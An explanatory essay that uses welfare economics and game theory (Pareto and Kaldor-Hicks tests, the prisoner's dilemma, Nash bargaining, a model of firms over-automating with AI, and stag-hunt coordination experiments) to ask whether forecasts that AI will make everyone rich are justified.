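# Does an outcome that would benefit everyone predict what happens in economic transitions?

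## What "best for everyone" means, and what game theory predicts

An economic transition is a large change in how a society produces things and how its members earn a living, such as the spread of factories or the opening of a country to foreign trade. Transitions often raise total output, which could in principle be divided so that everyone is richer. Forecasters sometimes identify an outcome that would benefit everyone and assume that it will happen. Welfare economics defines exactly what "everyone benefits" can mean. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, gives reasons to expect or doubt such an outcome.

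Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, has made a prominent forecast of this kind about artificial intelligence. On September 29, 2026, he told reporters at the White House that "by far the most likely outcome" was an age of abundance with "universal high income" (Kanchwala, 2026). He contrasted this with universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that covers only basic needs. He had made the same prediction in November 2025, when he said that robots would "make everyone wealthy" (Fortune, 2025).

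At the White House, Musk added that everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone present. A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). Musk answered that jobs have always changed. Whole buildings of people once calculated bank interest by hand, he said, and nobody wants that work back. He is probably right about that, but his example leaves out what happened to those people in the years after machines took over their work. Economists call the loss of a job or of tasks to a machine, a program or an import "displacement". Some evidence also supports the reporter's point about access. Stanciuc notes that the United States spends almost twice as much per person on healthcare as comparable rich countries, and that 26.7 million Americans went all of last year without health insurance.

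After Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that money would not matter by 2036, the Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would hold "only if the politics permits this great abundance", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*. Khosla had given his reasons in the 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, where he expects AI to make labor less valuable relative to capital and warns that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability, especially if a democracy drifts without strong policy. He believes redistribution and minimum living standards can prevent this, because capitalism exists "by permission of democracy".

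Musk and Khosla broadly agree about what the machines will be able to produce. Most of the assumptions Hilotin (2026) lists in *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance' for everyone* are also about production: cheap and reliable robots, plentiful energy, and better AI medicine. Khosla's condition is about who receives the output, which engineering progress does not determine.

### A machine, its owner, its customers and its workers

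Suppose a packing plant could buy a machine that does the work of ten employees. After paying for the machine, the owner would earn $500,000 more a year. Customers would save $300,000 a year through lower prices. The ten workers would find other jobs at lower pay and lose $400,000 a year between them.

The gains come to $800,000 and the losses to $400,000, so the machine is a potential Pareto improvement, a change whose winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. It becomes a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, only if the losers receive enough compensation, meaning money, guarantees or rights. If the owner pays the workers $450,000 a year, the owner is still $50,000 ahead, the workers are $50,000 ahead and the customers keep their $300,000. That is a jointly beneficial outcome, a feasible outcome that leaves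 every party better off than a stated alternative, in this case the plant as it runs today.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Today's plant is inefficient because installing the machine and compensating the workers would make all three groups better off. But installing the machine is efficient even without compensation, if the plant has no other way to increase the total. Once the machine is running and the workers have left with nothing, any money they might receive has to come from the owner or the customers. So an efficient outcome may be very unequal and may leave some people worse off than the inefficient one it replaced.

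In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging policies by whether they are potential Pareto improvements, a test now often called the Kaldor-Hicks test. Kaldor's example was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes him as arguing that an economist need only show that the rest of the community could fully compensate the landlords and still be better off. Whether the landlords should actually be compensated was, he wrote, "a political question". But Vilfredo Pareto, the Italian economist for whom Pareto improvements are named, had wanted compensation to count only if it was actually paid, as Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) document from an article he wrote in 1894.

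Kaldor's position is at least arguable as a way of judging policies, but it is a poor guide to what will happen. The claim that "AI will generate enough wealth to make everyone rich" describes a potential Pareto improvement. To conclude that "AI will make everyone rich", which would be an actual Pareto improvement, one must also assume that the compensation Kaldor left to politics will be paid.

### The verdict depends on the alternative

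Any claim that people will be "better off" compares one outcome with another, but speakers often don't say what the alternative is. The machine without compensation can pass or fail depending on which alternative they have in mind. The figures below are in thousands of dollars a year.

| The machine without compensation, compared with | Owner | Customers | Workers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
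| The plant as it runs today | +500 | +300 | −400 | Potential Pareto improvement only |
| The plant closing, after a rival buys the same machine | +700 | 0 | 0 | Pareto improvement |
| The machine with a payment of 450 to the workers | +450 | 0 | −450 | Neither |

In the second row, a competitor elsewhere has already bought the machine. If this plant doesn't install one too, it closes, the owner loses $200,000 a year, the workers still lose their $400,000, and customers get the lower prices from the competitor. Compared with that outcome, installing the machine harms nobody. An owner who says this and a worker who says the machine costs each worker $40,000 a year can both be right, because they are comparing it with different outcomes.

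Stiglitz (1998), in *The Private Uses of Public Interests*, describes a real dispute of this kind from his years on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. Public dams in the United States were selling electricity far below the market price, and many lacked the budget to expand. The Council proposed to let private firms bid for the right to add capacity and sell the extra power at market prices, while existing customers kept their present supply at the present price. Nobody would lose compared with the status quo, but the plan failed. Some customers expected the government to expand the dams eventually and sell them the extra power cheaply too, and the plan would leave them worse off than that. Stiglitz gives more weight to a different fear, that the existing subsidy would be removed next and that no government could credibly promise to keep it. Economists call this a commitment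 problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side could later break its promise and nobody could stop it.

Khosla says that if AI develops as he expects, everyone will be "better off than in a world without it". That is a fairly low standard. A country could meet it even if most of the gains went to a few owners of capital, as long as everyone else had a little more than they would have had without AI. Meeting it also wouldn't guarantee that a displaced worker ends up better off than she is now, which is probably the comparison she would make.

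When a transition changes what an economy produces as well as how much, both the transition and its reversal can pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. In a small example with the same structure as his, Adam gets two points of satisfaction from a loaf of bread and one from a bottle of wine, while Eve gets one from a loaf and two from a bottle.

- In the first situation there are 8 loaves and 4 bottles. Adam has 2 loaves (4 points) and Eve has everything else (14 points).
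- In the second there are 4 loaves and 8 bottles. Eve has 2 bottles (4 points) and Adam has everything else (14 points).

If society moves from the first situation to the second, Adam could give Eve 5 bottles, which would restore her 14 points and leave him with 9, more than the 4 he started with, so the move passes the test. If society then moves back, Eve could give Adam 5 loaves, which would restore his 14 points and leave her with 9, so the return passes too. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains that adding up dollars avoids this problem when relative prices stay the same, which is roughly true for one machine in one plant. But when a transition makes some goods nearly free and others scarce, asking whether the winners could compensate the losers may not rank the two situations.

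### What people do when they choose separately

Non-cooperative game theory studies situations where nobody can enforce a promise, so each player does what is best for them given what the others do. Its standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice, even if the players dislike the result.

The best-known illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer both the same terms. Each cell of the table gives the first suspect's years in prison, then the second's.

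| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays silent** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **First confesses** | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

If the second suspect stays silent, the first can confess and go free instead of serving one year. If the second confesses, the first can confess and serve five years instead of ten. Confessing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. The second suspect faces the same choice, so both confess and serve five years. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient, because both suspects would prefer to serve one year each.

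Both suspects can see from the table that they would be better off if both stayed silent. Talking beforehand would not help much, because each would still do better by promising silence and then confessing. The problem is an externality, a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on others and does not enter that person's decision. If the second suspect stays silent, the first saves one year by confessing and adds nine to the second's sentence. A forecaster who looked for the outcome that benefits both suspects would wrongly predict silence.

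In many situations, the outcome that benefits everyone is also an equilibrium. In an ordinary sale, for example, the buyer and the seller each gain by going ahead. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, two people who expect to keep facing each other may stay silent for fear of retaliation, although confessing every time is also an equilibrium. So a forecaster can't infer much from the existence of a jointly beneficial outcome without knowing which game people are playing.

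Economists have also proved that separate choices lead to an efficient result in one setting, a competitive market. Stiglitz reads this result, the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, as a list of the conditions under which a market equilibrium is Pareto efficient, though many people read it as a vindication of Adam Smith's invisible hand. There must be no externalities, and there must be markets for everything that matters, including insurance against every risk. Information must also be good enough. He and Bruce Greenwald showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, there is always some government intervention that could make everyone better off. They did not show that a government would find that intervention and adopt it. *Markets, States, and Institutions* also rejects the presumption that institutions outside the market will fill the gaps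 efficiently. Even where all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only efficiency, and the outcome that cost the ten workers $400,000 a year was efficient.

### What people would agree to if agreements held

Cooperative game theory assumes instead that players can make binding agreements, and on that assumption it does predict efficient outcomes. The standard model is the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Two parties can reach any of a set of agreements, and each receives a fallback payoff if they fail to agree. If an agreement gives them u₁ and u₂, and their fallback payoffs are d₁ and d₂, Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

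Nash derived this formula from four requirements:

- The agreement is Pareto efficient.
- Parties in identical positions get identical shares.
- The units in which someone measures satisfaction make no difference.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway leaves the result unchanged.

Nash assumed efficiency, the first item on the list, on the reasonable ground that two people who can sign any contract will not sign one that wastes money. Because efficiency is an assumption of the model, the model cannot be evidence that real bargaining is efficient. It does describe how the parties divide the gains, which depends mostly on what each would get without a deal.

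Suppose the owner and the ten workers bargain over a payment, with satisfaction measured in dollars. The table shows the result for three fallbacks, in thousands of dollars a year compared with the plant today.

| What happens if the talks fail | Payment to workers | Owner | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine stays out | 450 | +50 | +50 |
| The owner installs it, and a strike costs the owner 200 | 100 | +400 | −300 |
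| The owner installs it at no extra cost | 0 | +500 | −400 |

All three results are efficient. In the middle row, the deal also leaves each side $100,000 better off than if the talks had failed, but the workers are still $300,000 a year worse off than they were before anyone considered buying the machine. A prediction that both sides will find a deal that benefits them can therefore be correct even when one side ends up much poorer.

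The Coase theorem, based on a 1960 argument by the economist Ronald Coase, extends this reasoning to legal rights. It holds that parties who can bargain without cost and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the initial rights. The owner therefore installs the machine either way, but he must pay the workers to give up their right to their jobs if they have one, and pays nothing if he already has the right to install it.

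Bargaining would also prevent a change whose losses exceed its gains. Suppose the machine would raise the owner's profit by $300,000 and cost the workers $400,000, without lowering anyone's prices. Workers with a right to their jobs would not sell that right at any price the owner could afford. If they had no such right, they would offer him perhaps $350,000 a year not to use the machine, and he would accept.

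The result fails if this less profitable machine also saves customers $300,000. The total gain is now $600,000 against a loss of $400,000, so an efficient bargain would bring the machine in. But the customers are thousands of people who each stand to save a few dollars, and nobody is going to organize them to outbid the workers. The owner and the workers strike their deal, and the machine stays out. For the theorem to apply, everyone affected has to take part in the bargaining, the rights have to be clear, and some outside power has to enforce the agreement. Private information can also prevent a deal. If neither side knows what the deal is worth to the other, each may hold out for too much, and the bargain can collapse even though both know there are gains to share.

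Stiglitz judges these conditions so restrictive that the theorem gives "little guidance" about when markets will fail or when governments could improve on them. He also argues that if such bargaining worked well, people would quickly agree on Pareto improvements, in government as well as in business. (The political Coase theorem is the claim that societies do bargain their way to efficient policies, whoever holds power.) In Washington he found few changes that would have harmed nobody. Many would have hurt only a small group, but a gain for "almost everyone" was rarely enough to get a policy adopted. This is one insider's account, and he had advocated several of the failed proposals. Still, these were fairly small reforms with modest sums at stake, so one might have expected them to be the easy cases.

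### Whether, when, and who gains

A forecast that a transition will benefit everyone makes three claims at once, and each needs its own test.

The first question is whether the beneficial change happens at all. The plan for the dams would have left every current customer with the same power at the same price, and it still failed.

The second is when the change happens. Stiglitz had successes too, including a simpler pension plan for small businesses, which passed so easily that he wondered why nobody had done it earlier. Government bonds that protect savers against inflation also went through, after a process he describes as long and difficult. "It happened in the end" is a fair summary when a pension rule is delayed by a few years, but a much worse one when the people harmed by a transition grow old before the gains arrive.

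The third question is who gains, group by group, compared with an alternative the forecaster has named. We can't tell this from a rise in average income, because the average also rises when the machine comes in and the ten workers get nothing.

Musk answers all three questions confidently: abundance is by far the most likely result, money stops mattering by 2036, and everyone benefits. The third answer has the least support. Kanchwala notes that when Musk predicted a universal high income at a British summit in 2023, he did not explain how it would differ from a basic income. Khosla makes the first answer depend on politics and concedes part of the second, since he expects that the transition "may be painful in the short term for those displaced". His third answer relies on democratic governments to redistribute the gains, which requires voters and legislators to agree on a payment and keep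 making it.

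## When competition pushes firms past the point that is best for all of them

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which firms replace more workers than is good for the firms themselves, even though every firm can see exactly how layoffs reduce spending. Some people predict instead that companies will stop short of replacing so many workers that nobody can afford their products. They reason that most customers pay with wages, so every company would lose from layoffs on that scale. This is another forecast that assumes events will lead to an outcome because everyone would prefer it.

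### Each firm keeps the saving and shares the loss

In the model, N identical firms sell the same product. Each task yields one unit of output, whether one worker or the AI does it. A worker costs the wage w and the AI costs c, so a firm saves s = w − c on every task it automates. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further one is harder to integrate. A firm that automates a fraction α of its tasks pays an extra kα²/2 per job, where k measures how difficult integration is.

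Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on this product, and owners spend nothing on it. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the product by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

All the firms produce the same amount and sell at the same price, so each receives 1/N of whatever customers spend. When one firm automates one more task, total spending falls by ℓ but its own revenue falls by only ℓ/N. Its competitors bear the rest, while it keeps the whole saving s. It goes on automating until the cost of integrating the next task, kα, has risen to s − ℓ/N. If the firms instead chose one common rate to maximize their combined profit, they would count the whole loss ℓ. This gives three formulas, which hold as long as both rates lie between 0 and 1:

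- Equilibrium rate: (s − ℓ/N)/k
- Jointly best rate for the firms: (s − ℓ)/k
- Gap between them: ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

Layoffs at other firms reduce a firm's revenue, but they don't change what it gains from automating its own next task. Automating at the equilibrium rate is therefore each firm's dominant strategy, as confessing is in the prisoner's dilemma, even if it foresees the harm. The writer John Ganz (2026) argues in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* that the paper restates Karl Marx's account of "coercive" competition, which forces firms into choices that are rational for each of them but destructive for the system they all depend on.

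The gap grows with the number of competitors and disappears if there is only one firm. This is an unusual argument for monopoly, and it depends on the model's assumption that output is fixed. Economists object to monopoly mainly because a monopolist sells less in order to charge more, which it cannot do in this model.

### Seven firms

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3 per task, so s = 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the product and recover 30% of lost wages, so ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. Let k = 1 and N = 7. These are Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values, not estimates from data.

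A firm that automates a task loses only 0.05 of its own revenue, so each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although automating 35% would maximize their combined profit. The next table gives one firm's gain in profit per job, compared with a market in which nobody automates.

| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.029 |
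| **This firm automates 65%** | 0.106 | 0.016 |

Each of the seven firms earns more at 65%, whatever the other six do. A firm that holds back alone ends up with less than it earned before AI arrived. All seven therefore choose 65%, and each gains 0.016 per job instead of the 0.061 it could have gained.

Workers lose more than owners do:

| | No automation | Jointly best for firms (35%) | Equilibrium (65%) |
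|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' gain in profit, per job | 0 | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| Workers' income, per original job | 1 | 0.755 | 0.545 |
| Fall in the product's price, per unit | 0 | 0.123 | 0.228 |

Going from 35% to the equilibrium of 65% costs owners 0.045 per job and workers 0.21, so both groups are better off at 35%. But workers are still worse off at 35% than with no automation, because they have lost almost a quarter of their income. The owners' gain of 0.061 is too small to cover the workers' loss of 0.245.

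"Jointly best" therefore means best for the firms. The paper also works out what a planner who cares about workers' income as well as profits would choose. With these numbers, even a planner who valued a dollar for workers half as much as a dollar for owners would allow no automation.

### Pigou's road and the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is computer scientists' standard measure of how much people lose by choosing separately. It is the ratio of the total cost in equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. The usual example goes back to 1920, when the English economist Arthur Pigou wrote about a choice between two roads.

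In the modern version, 1,000 drivers commute between the same two towns. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes if everybody uses it, 30 if half do, and so on in proportion. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. If half the drivers took the wide road, they would still spend 60 minutes, but the other half would spend only 30, for an average of 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that no road network, however complicated, has a higher ratio if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. If travel times rise more steeply, the ratio can be much larger.

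For the seven firms, the best possible gain is about 3.8 times the equilibrium gain, a much larger ratio than in the road example. But the ratio depends on whether the total includes profit the firms already had. If they earned 0.9 per job before AI arrived, their total profit at the best level (35%) would be only about 1.05 times their total profit at equilibrium (65%).

Pigou proposed charging people for the harm they cause others. A toll worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would send half the drivers to the wide road. But those who stayed on the narrow road would drive for 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30, so no driver would be better off than before. The whole gain would be the toll revenue, and who benefited would depend on how the government spent it.

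### Why the paper favors a tax on each automated task

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare several policies by asking whether they change what a firm gains from automating one more task.

A universal basic income, in their model, pays everyone the same amount whether or not they have lost a job. This adds a constant to spending, which raises each firm's revenue by the same amount at 35% as at 65%, so every firm still chooses 65%. If new firms can enter the market, the extra spending may attract some and make the race worse. Payments that go only to displaced workers do better because they raise η, which reduces the loss of demand. The paper warns against judging every kind of basic income by this result.

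A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. A firm that keeps 75% of its profit still prefers whichever choice earns more before tax. Giving workers a share of profits helps a little, since they spend part of it on the product. But if workers received half of all profits in this case, firms would still automate about 64% of tasks.

An agreement among the firms would work if all seven signed and kept it. Even six of them, acting together, would choose 40%. But any one firm could raise its gain from 0.061 to 0.106 by breaking the agreement. The paper gives two reasons why the threat of retaliation would not prevent this: rivals cannot observe how much of its work a firm has automated, and a firm that has automated is unlikely to reverse the change. Both reasons are more convincing for thousands of small call centers than for seven large companies whose layoffs are in the news.

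Bargaining between a firm and its own workers, which the Coase theorem might suggest as a solution, would leave most of the problem unsolved. It could produce severance pay, which would make automation less attractive and keep some spending in the market. But competitors, who bear six-sevenths of the lost revenue, are not part of the negotiation.

A tax on each automated task changes the firm's decision directly. The right amount is the part of the loss that falls on competitors, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.30 here. The firm then gains 0.7 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.35 from its first automated task and stops automating at 35% of tasks.

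As with the toll, much depends on who gets the revenue, which is 0.105 per job. If the government keeps it, owners end up 0.044 worse off than before AI and would prefer the untaxed race. If the government refunds it to firms in equal shares, owners end up 0.061 better off than before AI, and workers benefit only from the jobs the tax saves. If it all goes to displaced workers, it covers about 43% of their losses. Returning a little over 0.06 to owners and giving the rest to workers would leave both groups better off than in the untaxed race, but workers would still be much poorer than before AI.

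The authors also see practical difficulties with the tax. A tax in one country could push automation abroad, and the government would have to measure how much each firm automates, though it can demand records that competitors cannot. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All...*, accepts the tax but rejects the paper's conclusions about basic income. He would let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for instance through a four-day week at full pay, a dividend for displaced workers or lower prices. In the paper's model, the exemption for lower prices would be a large loophole, because competition lowers every firm's price anyway.

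The case for the tax also depends on AI being fairly hard to integrate. If k were 0.3 instead of 1, both formulas would give rates above 100%. Firms would automate everything, and doing so would also maximize their combined profit. The gap would be zero, so the tax would have nothing to correct, and workers would keep 30% of their income. The remaining problem would be who receives the money, so the paper recommends a basic income funded by a tax on profits in that case. According to the March 2026 abstract, "only" an automation tax could correct the distortion. The later version's abstract drops that word and describes the model as one of "a transitioning economy".

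### Buyers gain when prices fall

The paper calls the loss from excess automation a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that is nobody else's gain. In the basic model, that claim leaves out the product's buyers. Output is the same at 35% as at 65%, and firms always sell all of it, so when spending falls, the only change in the product market is a lower price. Customers who still have their incomes get more for their money.

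Between 35% and 65%, the price falls by a further 0.105 per unit. Owners lose 0.045, so owners and buyers together gain 0.06. The finding that both sides lose is correct for owners and the industry's workers, but a retired person who buys the product and owns no shares is better off because of the race.

Adding the workers' loss of 0.21 brings the total back to a loss of 0.15, so the extra automation is still wasteful in this example, but for a different reason. The revenue that firms take from one another is a saving for buyers, so the two cancel out. When a firm replaces a worker, it saves 0.7 and the worker loses 0.7, which leaves the cost of integrating the machine as a net loss. A monopolist would do the same, so competition is no longer the root of the problem once buyers and workers are counted.

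Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge part of this. When they let AI produce more per task than a person does, they find that firms automate even more, because each hopes to take customers from the others. They add that their welfare measure counts flows of money, so it understates what people gain from cheaper goods. They do not conclude that better AI makes society worse off overall.

### Where the owners' money goes

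The model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the product. If they spent half, the seven firms would automate about 61% of tasks, which is only slightly better. The more serious objection is that owners spend or save their profits somewhere, which creates demand in other industries.

Finviz quotes one such objection from the economist MacDonell, who was responding to a widely read essay about AI layoffs that the paper cites. He argues that production generates income, and that whoever receives it will probably spend or invest it. If they don't, he says, the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates. He also argues that the American economy is limited by supply, not demand.

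The paper's answer has two parts. The first is that rich people already have most of the ordinary goods they want, so they spend additional money on luxuries and financial assets, and a maker of cheap clothing cannot quickly switch to yachts. This explains why some industries would suffer, but yacht builders would gain, and a model of one industry cannot show the net effect. The second part concerns interest rates. The authors concede that if rates can fall far enough, other people's spending and investment replace the lost demand, and the standard theory gives no reason for a corrective tax. They argue that the loss is real if rates are already close to zero or if displaced workers cannot borrow. They offer this as a supporting argument and do not include it in the model.

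Interest rates in the United States are not near zero in 2026. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, find that adopting a technology first raises demand and inflation, because firms invest heavily before they become more productive. In their model, this also holds for labor-saving automation. They also examined loans from large American banks. Since early 2023, credit commitments for investment have grown about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the AI buildout than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though the suppliers' interest rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. So far, AI seems to be adding to total demand.

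Workers can still lose their jobs while demand is strong. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook has warned of this case. If AI raises both productivity and unemployment, she said, the Fed may be unable to reduce that unemployment without also raising inflation, according to MishTalk's *Fed's Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI Job Losses*. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), at the Bank of Canada, likewise find that AI adoption in one sector causes short-run labor market trouble whatever happens to inflation. In their model, automation raises prices in both sectors, whereas in *The AI Layoff Trap* it lowers them.

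Owners may not lose even if demand does fall. The Jackpot's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* summarizes a model of the whole economy in which firms again ignore how their own automation affects everyone else's sales. Workers lose twice in the resulting slump, because output falls and their share of it shrinks, while owners' larger share supports their income. If this model is closer to the truth, owners have less reason to support a tax than the seven firms would, and the argument that restraint is in everybody's interest is weaker.

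### Workers who cannot borrow

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi base a separate argument on the second condition in *Inefficient Automation* (2025). They show that firms automate too much when displaced workers cannot borrow while they move to new jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the paper as the closest work to their own.

Suppose a firm could delay installing a machine by a year. The delay would cost the firm $21,000 next year and let a worker keep $20,000 in wages this year. She has rent to pay and no savings, so she would gladly pay the firm $25,000 next year in return for the delay, and both would gain. But that deal is effectively a loan, and neither the firm nor a bank will lend to someone who is about to lose her job, so the firm installs the machine now.

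This inefficiency doesn't depend on competition, since a monopolist would make the same choice. It doesn't depend on a fall in total demand either, so it could exist during an investment boom. Beraja and Zorzi would slow automation for the sake of workers, while the firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* would want less automation even if nobody cared about workers.

Their argument seems the stronger of the two reasons to expect harm from fast automation, because many people who lose their jobs cannot borrow much against future earnings, whatever the interest rate. It also suggests a different remedy. The government could address the cause directly by lending to displaced workers or insuring their wages.

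### Falling wages and better jobs

The basic model keeps wages fixed, but in practice they might fall as displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs. AI would then save firms less money, so they would automate less. With the numbers above, if the wage fell from 1 to 0.6, firms would automate 27% of tasks, while the rate best for all of them together would be 9%. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 18, but everyone still employed would have taken a 40% pay cut. Firms would stop automating altogether only if the wage fell to about 0.32, barely more than the cost of the AI.

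The result reverses if displaced workers move to jobs that pay more than their old ones. η is then above 1 and ℓ is negative, so automation adds to spending. Each firm captures only 1/N of the benefit it creates for all of them, so firms automate too little. For example, if workers ended up earning 20% more than before, the seven firms would automate about 71% of tasks when 80% would be best for them, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

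This is what optimists about AI expect, and the paper agrees that past transitions often reached it eventually, but adds that displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Both can be true, because the people who get the better jobs may not be the people who lost the old ones, or may get them only after many years. The model has a single period, so one value of η has to represent the whole path. Firms could be automating too fast in the first few years and too slowly later.

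### How large the effect is

Nobody seems to have measured this effect. The evidence that firms are already in such a race consists mostly of layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its head, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

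Companies can have other reasons for blaming layoffs on AI. In Gies College of Business' *The Economics of AI Anxiety* (2026), Robert Brunner argues that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and are now correcting the mistake. One executive told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI had provided "air cover" for the cuts. If Brunner is right, some of these layoffs would have happened without AI and are weak evidence about automation.

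Growth forecasts don't settle the question either. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas looked at a collection of forecasts for AI-driven growth, and all of them were positive. But he did not find any discussion of a possible collapse in demand in the economics papers behind them, so the positive forecasts don't show that forecasters considered this risk and rejected it.

Profits would be a better test. Most models predict that a cost-cutting technology will raise them, at least for a while. If an industry's profits fell while its firms laid off large numbers of people, that would be hard to explain without something like the race in *The AI Layoff Trap*. The authors say displacement has not yet reached the scale this test needs, and the effect may stay "too small to detect" if workers find new jobs quickly enough. They suggest looking first at customer support, software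 services and the back offices of banks, where regulators already collect much of the data.

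## When everyone waits for everyone else to change

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm gains by automating too much whatever its competitors do, so it has reason to break a promise to hold back. Other transitions stall because people are willing to make the change that benefits everyone, but only if enough others make it too. The better outcome is then a Nash equilibrium, since nobody who has reached it gains by being the only one to leave. But carrying on as before is also an equilibrium, so a group can stay there even though every member would prefer the better outcome.

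### The stag hunt

Game theorists illustrate this with the stag hunt, which goes back to an example Jean-Jacques Rousseau published in 1755. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch rabbits alone. The payoffs below come from a simple version in Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991). Each cell gives the first hunter's payoff, then the second's.

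| | Second hunts the stag | Second hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts the stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **First hunts rabbits** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A hunter who expects the other to go after the stag does best by joining in, so neither is tempted to cheat, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while one who hunts rabbits is sure to catch some. Hunting the stag is worth the risk only if the other hunter is more likely than not to join in.

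The risk grows quickly with the size of the group. If the hunt needs fifteen hunters and one absence ruins it, each hunter needs a better than even chance that all fourteen others will come. If they decide independently, each of them must be about 95% likely to come. A hunter can therefore choose rabbits without being selfish or confused.

A credible first move can solve the problem for two hunters. If the first visibly sets off after the stag, the second does best by following, and both get 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suspect who visibly stayed silent would get ten years, because the other would still do best by confessing.

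Talking can also be enough to get people to the better outcome. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) describes a 1992 experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross in which two players each earned 1,000 if both chose the risky option, while a player who chose the safe option always earned 800. Pairs often failed to reach the better outcome when they could not communicate. Many still failed when one player could send a message, but none did when both could.

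Messages are less convincing if a player who plays safe gains when the other takes the risk. Suppose the safe option pays 900 when the partner takes the risk and 700 when the partner doesn't. A player wants her partner to take the risk even if she intends to play safe, so she would promise to take it herself whether or not she meant it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990, and Devetag and Ortmann cite two later experiments that support it.

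### Fifteen students and seven numbers

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) ran the best-known experiments on this problem, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They put undergraduates at Texas A&M University in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student chose a whole number from 1 to 7, called "effort", without talking to the others. A student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen, minus $0.10 times their own number. After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest number.

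| Student's own number | Lowest in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | not possible | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | not possible | not possible | $0.70 |

Any number is an equilibrium if every student chooses it, and all of them would be best off if everyone chose 7. Their first choices varied widely but soon fell. Within ten rounds, 72% had reached 1, the lowest number, where a student earns $0.70 a round instead of the $1.30 each would earn if everyone chose 7.

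The students seem to have understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, 84% chose it at once and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. When the experimenters then restored the original payoffs, 84% of the students were choosing 1 within five rounds, even though the group had just been close to the best outcome.

Pairs who stayed together did much better with the same payoffs. Within seven rounds, 90% of these students were choosing 7. When the experimenters changed the pairings every round, choices drifted with no clear trend, so small group size alone does not explain the improvement. A student with a lasting partner has a reason to choose 7 at a loss for a round or two, because the partner may learn from it.

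### What gets people to the better outcome

Other researchers reproduced the large-group result many times, then looked for ways to prevent it. Devetag and Ortmann's survey lists many that worked, including more rounds to experiment, a larger reward for the best outcome, and groups that start small and admit new members who know the group's record.

Seeing what others choose helps people coordinate if they can see everyone. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2012), almost all groups reached the best equilibrium when players could watch everyone's choices in real time. When players sat in a circle and could see only their immediate neighbors' choices, watching did not help.

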